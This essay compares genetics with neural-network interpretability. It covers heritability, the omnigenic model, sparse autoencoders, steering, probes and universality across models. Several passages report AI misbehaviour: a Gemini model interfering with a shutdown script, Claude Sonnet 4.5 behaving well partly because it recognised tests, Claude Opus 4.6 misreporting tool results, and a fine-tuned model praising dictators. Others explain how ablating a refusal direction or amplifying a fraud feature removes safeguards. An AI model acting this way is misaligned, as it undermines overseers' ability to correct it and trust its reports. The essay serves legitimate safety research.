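Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is due to genetic differences whose effects add up. Family studies put it at about 80 per cent for height. By 2009 geneticists had linked at least 40 places in the genome to height, but together these explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. The title of the paper by Manolio and colleagues refers to this gap. They compared the missing heritability to dark matter, which physicists can detect by its influence but cannot see.

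Heritability was much easier to explain for some diseases than for others. Five places in the genome explained half the heritability of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, while 18 explained only 6 per cent for type 2 diabetes. Geneticists had not been able to tell which diseases would be simple from how they appear in patients and families.

### One part or ten thousand

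Suppose that people's heights have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, and that a single genetic variant, carried by half the population, causes all of the variation. Carriers must then be 12 centimetres taller than non-carriers. A geneticist could find the variant by studying a small group of people, and could then predict anyone's height exactly by checking one letter of their DNA.

Now suppose that 10,000 variants cause the variation instead. Half the population carries each one, independently of the others, and each adds the same amount d. The standard deviation is

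d × √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50d

so d is 0.12 centimetres, a hundredth of the effect of the single variant. Detecting an effect a hundred times smaller against the same background takes about 10,000 times as many people. Prediction also improves slowly:

| Variants known | Variation explained | Typical error of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 cm |
| 100 | 1% | 5.97 cm |
| 5,000 | 50% | 4.2 cm |
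| 9,900 | 99% | 0.6 cm |

Controlling height can require fewer variants than predicting it. Switching 50 variants to the version that increases height would add 6 centimetres, even though knowing those 50 would hardly help to predict anyone's height. The geneticist would have to be sure that the 50 variants affect height themselves, rather than just sitting near variants that do, and that they have no other important effects.

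### Where the missing heritability was

Real height turned out to be more like the second case.

| Year | Variants or regions found | Variation in height explained | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40 | 5% | 0.13% |
| 2014 | 697 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 2022 | 12,111 | 40% | 0.003% |

The last row comes from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022), which combined data on 5.4 million people. The variants it lists cluster in regions that cover about a fifth of the genome. The 40 per cent figure applies to people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the sample, and is nearly all the variation in height that common variants can explain in that group. In other populations the same variants explain only about 10 to 20 per cent. The underlying effects seem to be similar across populations, but many of the listed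 variants are only markers for a nearby cause. A marker that usually accompanies the cause in one population may not do so in another. A list can therefore predict well in the population it was compiled from and poorly in others, even when the biology is the same.

Much of the remainder lies in rare variants, which older studies did not measure well. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Across 34 traits and diseases, DNA accounted for an average of 88 per cent of the heritability that the study estimated from relatives. The figure was about 80 per cent for height but only 34 per cent for the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes.

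They got these totals by testing whether unrelated people with slightly more similar genomes also have slightly more similar traits. This method can show that the causes are somewhere in the DNA without identifying the variants. *Open problems in human trait genetics* separates three quantities: the variation that a prediction from known variants explains, the larger share that all measured DNA accounts for, and the still larger share that twin studies suggest. Larger samples should close the gap between the first two. The gap between the last two must mean that at least one of those estimates is wrong or incomplete.

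According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides of the argument over missing heritability accept the whole-genome result but disagree about what it shows. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that three methods now give an average heritability of around 30 per cent for such traits. Part of the heritability may have seemed missing because some older estimates were too high.

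### Core genes and all the others

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. The median variant is associated with a height difference of about 0.14 millimetres. When so many variants affect a trait, we are unlikely to learn something distinct about it from each one. In schizophrenia, variants near genes active in the brain matter most individually, but those near genes active throughout the body contribute more in total because there are more of them.

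Boyle's group proposed what they call the omnigenic model. A modest number of core genes affect a disease directly. Genes regulate one another in such a dense network, however, that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells has some influence on a core gene, and these peripheral genes account for most of the heritability. Suppose there are 100 core genes with an effect of 10 each and 10,000 peripheral genes with an effect of 2. If they vary independently and equally often, their contributions to the variation are in proportion to

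100 × 10² = 10,000 and 10,000 × 2² = 40,000

The peripheral genes account for four fifths of the variation, but someone trying to understand the disease would learn far more from a core gene. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned the proposal into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

Other geneticists agree that many genes matter but doubt the division between core and peripheral genes. Wray and colleagues (2018) question whether it is useful to assume that only a few genes play key roles in a common disease, and they draw different conclusions about which experiments to do next. If core genes exist, laboratories should look for them, and if they don't, laboratories might do better to collect more data and improve their predictions. Boyle's group accepts that genes may fall along a scale from core to peripheral. In a reply to critics (Boyle,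 2017), the group maintains that it is no longer reasonable to expect every risk variant to have a straightforward mechanistic effect on disease.

### What counts as a working part

Geneticists have also argued about how much of the genome has a function. In 2012 ENCODE, a large project to annotate the human genome, announced that most of the genome had a biochemical function. It counted DNA as functional if researchers had seen some activity there in at least one type of cell, such as a protein attaching to the DNA or the cell copying it into RNA. Dan Graur and colleagues objected the next year that such activity doesn't show that the DNA has a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Critics also pointed to the onion, which has several times as much DNA as a human and presumably does not need it all.

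The biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting long stretches of random DNA into cells to see how much of it would look functional by ENCODE's standards. Brendan Camellato and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with a reversed human gene region. Yeast cells copied much of it into RNA, while mouse cells mostly left it inactive, so the amount of meaningless activity depends on the cell. Interpretability researchers have run a comparable test on untrained neural networks, in which sparse autoencoders still found many interpretable features.

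Another way to find out which parts matter is to build an organism with only those parts. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started from a bacterium with 901 genes, whose genome they had already synthesised. They wanted a cell so simple that they could determine what every gene did. They based their first design on the biochemical literature and on experiments that disrupted genes one at a time. They built it in eight segments and tested each in an otherwise complete genome. Only one segment gave living colonies, and those grew poorly.

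Such designs fail partly because genes, like attention heads, can have backups. A designer who relies on tests of one gene at a time may delete both genes that can do an essential job. The team had also missed many genes that a cell can live without but needs to grow well. After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a living cell with 473 genes. They did not know the function of 149 of them, almost a third.

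The result is sobering because the researchers had the whole sequence and could write any version of it. They still made a working cell before they understood it, by keeping whatever turned out to be necessary. Biologists have since worked out some of the unknown functions. By contrast, the researchers who rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand were working on a much smaller system and put in only what they thought they understood.

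### Treatments from an incomplete catalogue

Genetics has also led to cures, mostly for single-gene diseases. Rowe and Tenesa (2012), in *Human Complex Trait Genetics*, reported that researchers had found the genes for more than 3,000 diseases with simple patterns of inheritance. By November 2023, a standard catalogue listed 7,327 well-supported gene-disease links, according to *A genetic map of human metabolism across the allele frequency spectrum*.

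Scientists can identify a genetic fault long before doctors can repair it. By 1957 Vernon Ingram had shown that sickle-cell disease comes from a change to one amino acid, a building block of the protein haemoglobin. British and American regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for it, Casgevy, 66 years later. Casgevy does not correct the mutation. Doctors take out a patient's blood stem cells and disable a switch for another gene, BCL11A, which normally shuts down the form of haemoglobin made before birth, so the patient makes that form again. Geneticists had linked BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin through association studies. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia went further and treated a baby who had a rare liver disorder with an experimental edit designed for his own mutation.

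Common conditions with many causes can have good treatments too. Thousands of genetic variants influence cholesterol, but people with a broken copy of one gene, PCSK9, have unusually low levels and fewer heart attacks. Drugs that block the protein this gene encodes have been on sale since 2015. Statins also have a large effect on cholesterol, although common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block have only small effects. A variant may alter a protein's activity by a few per cent, whereas a drug can nearly stop it. A part with a small effect in the catalogue may therefore still be a good place to intervene.

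### Starting where sequencing ended

Developers of artificial networks have the weights from the start. Like geneticists in 2003, they still have to find out which parts do anything and what those parts do.

Association studies depend on the variants people already carry. Geneticists can rarely change a variant in a person and observe the effect, so they usually have to infer a cause from neighbouring variants. Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by changing parts of a network directly. But geneticists know where each letter of DNA begins and ends, whereas different tools for finding features in a network identify different units.

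The most famous catalogue of features is in "Scaling Monosemanticity", which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found features that responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to faults in computer code, flattery or fraudulent emails. When the researchers amplified the fraudulent email feature, the model drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. Anthropic applied the same technique to the bridge feature to make Golden Gate Claude, a harmless demonstration that was open to the public for a day.

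These demonstrations showed that adjusting some features in the catalogue could change the model's behaviour, but not that an engineer could repair a fault this way without creating others. In October 2024 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested features related to social bias. Moderate steering could shift the model's answers without much damage to its general abilities, but some features also changed biases that their labels did not suggest. Geneticists call the equivalent pleiotropy, and it is one reason doctors do not edit a gene just because it raises the risk of one disease.

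### Against simpler methods

By early 2025 researchers had begun to ask whether features did practical jobs better than simpler tools. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on recognising harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. They compared probes that used the model's raw activations with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The probes that used raw activations generalised better. Training the autoencoder on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team announced in March 2025 that it was giving such work a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers.

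The result makes sense if an autoencoder's dictionary is incomplete, because a probe on its features can miss information about harm that a probe on the raw activations can use. The DeepMind team still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring data when a researcher does not know what to look for. Probes are harder to use in that case because they need labelled examples of what they should detect.

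AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, compared ways of steering two versions of Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for bringing in the desired concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which for scores of 2, 1 and 2 is

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

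and is zero if any of the three is zero. A model that talked fluently about a bridge and ignored the question would therefore score nothing. Simply asking the model to bring in the concept worked best, followed by further training. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, either at steering or at detecting concepts.

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied later that year that AxBench had used the wrong features. A feature that becomes active when a text mentions bridges may have little influence on whether the model writes about them. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering with autoencoders worked much better and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples. This supports autoencoders as a steering tool to some extent, but it also shows a weakness in the catalogue, because the labels usually describe what activates a feature. An engineer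 who looked up "bridge" could easily pick a feature that has little effect on the output.

Prompting is also a more limited alternative than it appears from the scores. It works for behaviour that a developer can describe and that the model will adopt, so it cannot be used to expose a fault that nobody has noticed.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now preferred to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they could measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if it did not involve looking inside the model.

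An investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda earlier that year shows what they meant. In another group's experiment, a Gemini model had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this without needing a catalogue of features. They read the model's written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. It allowed the shutdown once they stated clearly that it should.

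In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Eric Ho of Goodfire uses the history of the steam engine to defend the more ambitious aim. Engineers built bigger boilers for a long time without a theory of heat, and the engines were useful, but some exploded. Thermodynamics later made them safer and more efficient. Leo Gao of OpenAI also argued for the more ambitious aim in December 2025, saying that a real understanding of mechanisms is more likely to hold in situations nobody has tested. Medicine has examples that support both sides. Casgevy depended on knowing a mechanism in detail, while doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

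### Faults that internal analysis found

The best cases since 2025 fall short of a full catalogue but are more useful than the benchmarks might suggest. Ho describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then began to praise dictators and talk of enslaving humanity. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model before and after similar harmful training. The feature that stood out was one that, in ordinary text, responded most to the words of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made the damaged model behave better. Nobody had known in advance to look for a feature like this, and the DeepMind team still recommended autoencoders for this kind of exploration. The lasting repair came from a little further training on good examples, which largely restored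 the model.

Developers have also begun to report internal analysis in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's outputs often stated that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of being tested and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. This would have been hard to discover from the model's answers alone.

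The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a smaller fault in which the model sometimes ran a tool, received one answer and reported another. Attribution graphs suggested that the model had already worked out its own answer and reported that instead. In both cases Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and the researchers knew which behaviour to investigate. In Anthropic's earlier exercise with a planted flaw, a team without access to the model's internals or training data failed to find the flaw. The successful teams had access to both, so the exercise does not show how much each helped.

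The most routine use requires hardly any understanding of how the model works. In January 2026 János Kramár and colleagues reported that Google had put probes into Gemini to detect misuse. A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. It resembles a blood test, which can be reliable even if nobody knows why the disease changes the blood.

### Is refusal a single-gene trait?

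If some behaviours of a model depend on one part and others on thousands, developers should know which are which before they attempt a repair. Refusal is the best-known candidate for the first kind. In 2024 Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues took open chat models and subtracted their average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. The difference is a direction r. They then removed it from the model's activations a, wherever the model wrote to its residual stream:

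a′ = a − (a · r) r

Here r has length 1, and the weighted sum a · r measures how much of r is present in a. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (2, 1), the sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and a′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of r. The altered models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

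Refusal resembles a single-gene trait in that it depends on one direction, but that direction is a weighted sum over thousands of neurons. Geneticists compute a similar sum when they predict height from 12,111 variants, and they don't consider the resulting score a gene. Refusal is simple only if the direction is a natural unit of the network. There is some reason to think it is, because later layers compute weighted sums of the residual stream, whereas no cell adds up a person's variants for height.

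Later work suggests that refusal is less simple. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control it, some of them independently of one another. Other researchers reported that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The single direction may be more like BCL11A, a convenient switch downstream of many causes. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that steering a small model with a refusal feature from a sparse autoencoder made it harder to trick but worse at unrelated tasks.

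A measurement could put behaviours on a common scale. Remove each part in turn, record how much the behaviour changes, and calculate

N = (sum of the effects)² / (sum of the squared effects)

N is 1 if one part has all the effect, and 10,000 if ten thousand parts have equal effects. If one part has an effect of 50 and a hundred others have 0.5 each, the total is 100, so half of the behaviour would depend on one part, and N is 10,000 / 2,525, or about 4.

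The number would mean little without some precautions. A researcher would have to choose the parts on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another, since the height variants predicted worst in populations unlike the original sample. She would also need to remove some parts together, because backup parts can hide the effect of removing just one, as they did in the minimal cell. She would have to state what she counts as a part, because N for refusal might be near 1 if she counts directions and in the thousands if she counts neurons. Finally, she would need to use random directions of the same size as a baseline.

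No such survey exists for a large model, so any list of spread-out behaviours is partly guesswork. Factual knowledge as a whole probably belongs on the list, since a model can hold millions of largely unrelated facts. Skill at long tasks probably does too, since it draws on many abilities at once. A developer could still detect a spread-out fault with a probe and reduce it by further training, much as doctors measure and treat high blood pressure without a list of its genetic causes.

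## Do findings about one network hold for others?

Much of what biologists know comes from a few species, such as the worm and the fruit fly, and applies to many others because living things share ancestors. An artificial network trained from scratch has no ancestors in this sense. If two such networks contain the same features or circuits, the similarity has another source, which affects how far a finding about one network should apply to the other.

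### Common descent and convergence

Because animals share ancestors, a gene from one species can work in a distantly related one. Biologists worked out much of the genetics of apoptosis, the form of cell death that Lazebnik studied, in *C. elegans*, a worm in which the same cells die at the same stage in every individual. In 1992 David Vaux and colleagues put BCL2, a human gene that protects cells from apoptosis, into these worms. Some cells that would normally have died survived, even though the ancestors of worms and people separated more than 500 million years ago.

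When two species share an ancestor, a finding about one is likely but not certain to hold for the other. In 2006, for example, six volunteers in London became severely ill after receiving an experimental antibody, TGN1412, that monkeys had tolerated.

Species can also resemble each other because they face the same problem, which biologists call convergent evolution. People and octopuses both need to form images, and both have eyes with a lens that focuses light on a sensitive layer, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple eye. The wiring of the two eyes is different. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In the octopus eye they run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot.

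Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest convergent evolution as an analogy for the similarities among artificial networks. It fits better than common descent when the networks were trained separately. Such networks may have similar data, tasks, architectures and training algorithms, so one would expect them to be similar where these factors allow few solutions and to differ elsewhere.

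Some models descend from earlier ones. Developers usually make a chat model by training an existing model further, so the new model inherits the old one's weights. Researchers can look in the same place in both models to see whether a circuit has survived. Developers can also train a new model on an older model's answers, which passes on behaviour but not weights, so the new model may do the same things through different mechanisms.

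### Curve detectors, and a test in mice

Two networks can compute the same feature with different circuits, or carry out the same algorithm using different features. The early evidence for universality concerned features. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). All four also had high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. These help a network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. The researchers had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, so preconceptions are unlikely to explain the finding.

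Olah's group pointed out that two neurons can respond to many of the same images and still detect different things, as a fur detector and a dog detector might. The group wanted to see the same features in several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights between them. They also did not know whether simple visual features were typical or an exception.

They suggested a more demanding test, which was whether biologists could find in a brain a feature first discovered in an artificial network. Some neuroscientists had told them that the high-low frequency detector was a candidate. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported something close to it in the mouse's primary visual cortex. They trained an artificial network to predict how the mouse's cells would respond, used it to create varied images that should excite a particular cell, and tested the images on living mice. Some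 cells responded to a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and to a texture in the other, even when the texture shifted. In natural images, the border between the two parts tended to match the edges of objects where fine detail met coarse.

The mouse result supports the prediction, since a mouse and an image network have little in common beyond processing images of the world. But the mouse cells do not exactly match the artificial detectors, and similar responses do not show that similar circuits produce them. Early vision is also where one would most expect convergence, since Olshausen and Field had already obtained edge detectors from the statistics of photographs alone. The mouse result is therefore little evidence that two language models represent flattery in the same way.

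### How many neurons recur

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct count of recurring neurons in language models. It compares five copies of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. If neurons don't recur under these conditions, they are even less likely to recur between models from different companies.

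They ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's best match in each of the other copies, meaning the neuron whose activations rose and fell most closely with its own. Some good matches would occur by chance among so many neurons. They therefore also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and calculated

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

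If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best matches among mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee's group called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed.

Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current word, or to medical text. Others affected the output, for example by making the model more likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050. These neurons also tended to lie at similar depths in the different copies.

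The paper reports that the share of universal neurons was 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2, 1.23 per cent in the medium GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. Model size cannot fully explain these differences, because Pythia-160M is close in size to the small GPT-2 but had a much lower share.

These low figures are for neurons, not features. A feature that belongs to a single neuron in one copy may be spread over fifty neurons in another, and this method would miss it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that compared features from sparse autoencoders and found significant agreement between models. Even so, a researcher who catalogued the neurons of one GPT-2 model could reuse very little of the catalogue on even the most similar model.

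Nandan's group followed the universal neurons through training in five small GPT-2 models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.71 per cent at three quarters, and more than 80 per cent of those that were universal at one stage still were at the next. Switching off universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off other neurons, especially in the first layer. This comparison needs repeating, because the paper also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons made very little difference. Taken literally, that would mean a model can do without about 94 per cent of its neurons.

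### The same algorithm with different parts

Small networks trained on arithmetic show how two networks can agree on an algorithm and still have few parts in common. Suppose a network has to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. It can turn each number into an angle, add the angles and look for the hour that matches the result. One network might use 30 degrees for each hour and another 150:

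| Degrees per hour | Angle for 9 | Angle for 5 | Sum | Angle for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270° | 150° | 420°, which is the same as 60° | 60° |
| 150 | 1,350°, the same as 270° | 750°, the same as 30° | 300° | 300° |

Both networks get the right answer by adding rotations. But a neuron that tracks the first angle would have no counterpart in the second network, so someone searching for matching neurons could miss that the two networks work the same way.

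In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this idea to other tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and a network can represent each one as a matrix, a table of numbers that generalises a rotation. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians can list every basic set of matrices that works this way. The network Chughtai's group studied most closely used two of the six non-trivial sets. It learned the first after about 250 passes through the training data and the second only after about 50,000.

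Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to compose elements of mathematical groups. Networks with different random starting weights varied in which representations of the group they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their results support weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but count against strong universality, in which they share features and circuits.

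Researchers dispute even the shared algorithm. Later in 2023, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same rearrangements and concluded that the networks used a different method, based on sorting the rearrangements into groups. As with the helix and the lookup table for addition, researchers had access to every weight and still disagreed about the algorithm. They can hardly establish that two networks share an algorithm before they agree on what either one is doing.

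The case for shared circuits is stronger for some simple mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues cite induction heads, which researchers have found in many language models. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. One could supply the name in the earlier Aunt Sally example. Text often repeats itself and attention is well suited to copying, so it makes sense that many transformers learn this mechanism. There is less reason to expect networks to share a circuit for an unusual task that they could perform in several ways.

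### Do representations converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In their data, the language models that predicted text best also had representations most like those of vision models.

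The claim is about relations among examples, not individual neurons. A researcher gives photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checks whether photographs that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. If a photograph of a cat is close to one of a dog, their captions should be close too.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size alone can inflate the scores in these comparisons. Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, and with a fixed number of examples this chance score grows with layer width. Depth adds another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have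 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger's group shuffled the examples so that a photograph of a cat might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which examples were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The group therefore proposes the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on "who is near whom".

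Measures based on neighbours are less vulnerable to this problem because they hardly depend on width. If each of 1,001 examples has ten neighbours among the other 1,000, two unrelated models will agree on an average of 1 per cent of them. The surviving agreement is therefore probably real, but the shuffled comparison shows only that the two representations are related, not that training is the reason. Two untrained networks that receive the same images can also have similar representations. Simon and colleagues note that in simple random networks the similarity follows from the law of large numbers.

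The evidence that networks resemble one another is strongest for what they do. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with very different architectures that turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. The evidence is also fairly good for shared relations among examples and shared low-level visual features. The evidence for shared algorithms comes mostly from small networks and is disputed, and only a few simple circuits are known to recur widely. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from convergent evolution, because the task constrains the result more tightly than the parts that produce it.

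### The argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers pay too little attention to where a network's parts come from. Her first example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans thought the other bird was welcoming an honoured guest. Once biologists understood how the cuckoo's habit had evolved, they could see that the cuckoo was deceiving the other bird. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at a finished network can be misled by a similarly appealing story.

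A feature might be left over from an earlier stage of training, as the human tailbone is left over from a tail, or it might be a side effect that never had a use. Switching it off does not always show whether the network uses it, because this can put the network in an unfamiliar state and disturb other parts. Saphra recommends also looking at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she describes a language model in which an internal structure appeared just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar, which suggests that the two are connected.

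Neurons that favour one class of image are a good example of a structure that makes more sense with its history. Morcos's group had found that such neurons were not especially important in finished networks, which left open why networks develop them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them through training in ResNet-50, an image network. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

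(average for its favourite class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and fell over the next few. Switching off the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less than switching off neurons at random.

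The researchers then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in these layers. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass through the training data. The selective neurons therefore seem to help the network start learning and then remain after they are no longer needed. Ranadive's group suspects that later layers first rely on crude class detectors in earlier ones and then learn something better, but it has not shown this. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered, so these neurons may speed up learning without being essential to it.

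In the ResNet-50 experiment, whether highly selective neurons were dispensable depended on when and how strongly the researchers suppressed them. This also complicates Saphra's claim, made to Quanta Magazine, that networks perform better if researchers prevent them from developing such neurons.

Simon and colleagues share Saphra's general view. They adapt the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and write that a network's mechanisms may be easiest to understand through the processes that produce them. They want a mathematical theory of training to explain when features form and why they often correspond to directions. No such theory exists yet for networks as complex as language models.

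Training differs from natural selection, in which mutations occur without regard to whether they help and selection acts on a population over generations. A training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight in a single network to reduce the error. The selective neurons in ResNet-50 lost their importance during the training of one network, so they are perhaps more like a structure that an embryo needs and an adult does not. Researchers also know exactly what training rewards, whereas biologists usually infer what selection favoured in the distant past.

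Researchers can also rerun a network's history, which biologists can do only with fast-growing organisms. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of bacteria from one ancestor and began freezing samples at regular intervals. One population eventually evolved the ability to feed on citrate with oxygen present. When his group regrew frozen samples from that population, only the later ones evolved the ability again, so an earlier change had probably made this more likely. A researcher can do the same experiment on a network by restarting training from saved checkpoints and changing one thing at a time.

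Researchers do not always need a network's training history to explain how it works. William Harvey explained the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. Saphra accepts that researchers can make simple claims about a finished network without studying its training, and that claims about causes still require interventions. The history is most useful when a part has no obvious purpose, or when researchers want to know whether another network is likely to develop the same part.

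### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers often study small models because large ones are expensive or private. This works well for some questions. Simon and colleagues give the example of choosing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, but theorists have found a way to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly the same. Developers can then find that rate on a narrow model and use it on a large one. The theory strictly applies only in the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

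Nobody has a comparable rule for circuits. Under weak universality, studying a small model can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest what to look for in a large one, but the large model may use a different version of it or another mechanism entirely. The small model may also lack the behaviour in question. AI researchers sometimes use the term "model organism" for a model in which they have deliberately planted a flaw, and here there is even less reason to expect a likeness. A mouse is a model organism for human biology partly because it shares ancestors with people, but a planted flaw may have little in common with one that arises in ordinary training.

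This question is more pressing because developers replace models quickly. Cammarata's group spent months on ten curve detectors, while Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over four months apart. A detailed map of one model could be out of date before it is finished, unless the next model starts from its weights. Developers of commercial models seldom say whether it does.

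A test for a mechanism is likely to stay useful longer than a map of where it sits in one network. To look for induction heads, a researcher can give a model a random sequence of words twice and see which attention heads, during the repeat, attend to the word that followed the current one the first time. This takes minutes on a new transformer and works wherever the heads are. Similarly, a researcher who finds a mechanism in a small model could write down the predictions that follow from it, then check them in models of several sizes and from several random starts before relying on the mechanism in a large model. Outsiders can rarely do this with the largest models. Saphra says that companies seldom share checkpoints from training, and that researchers even more rarely get to compare several training runs of a large model.
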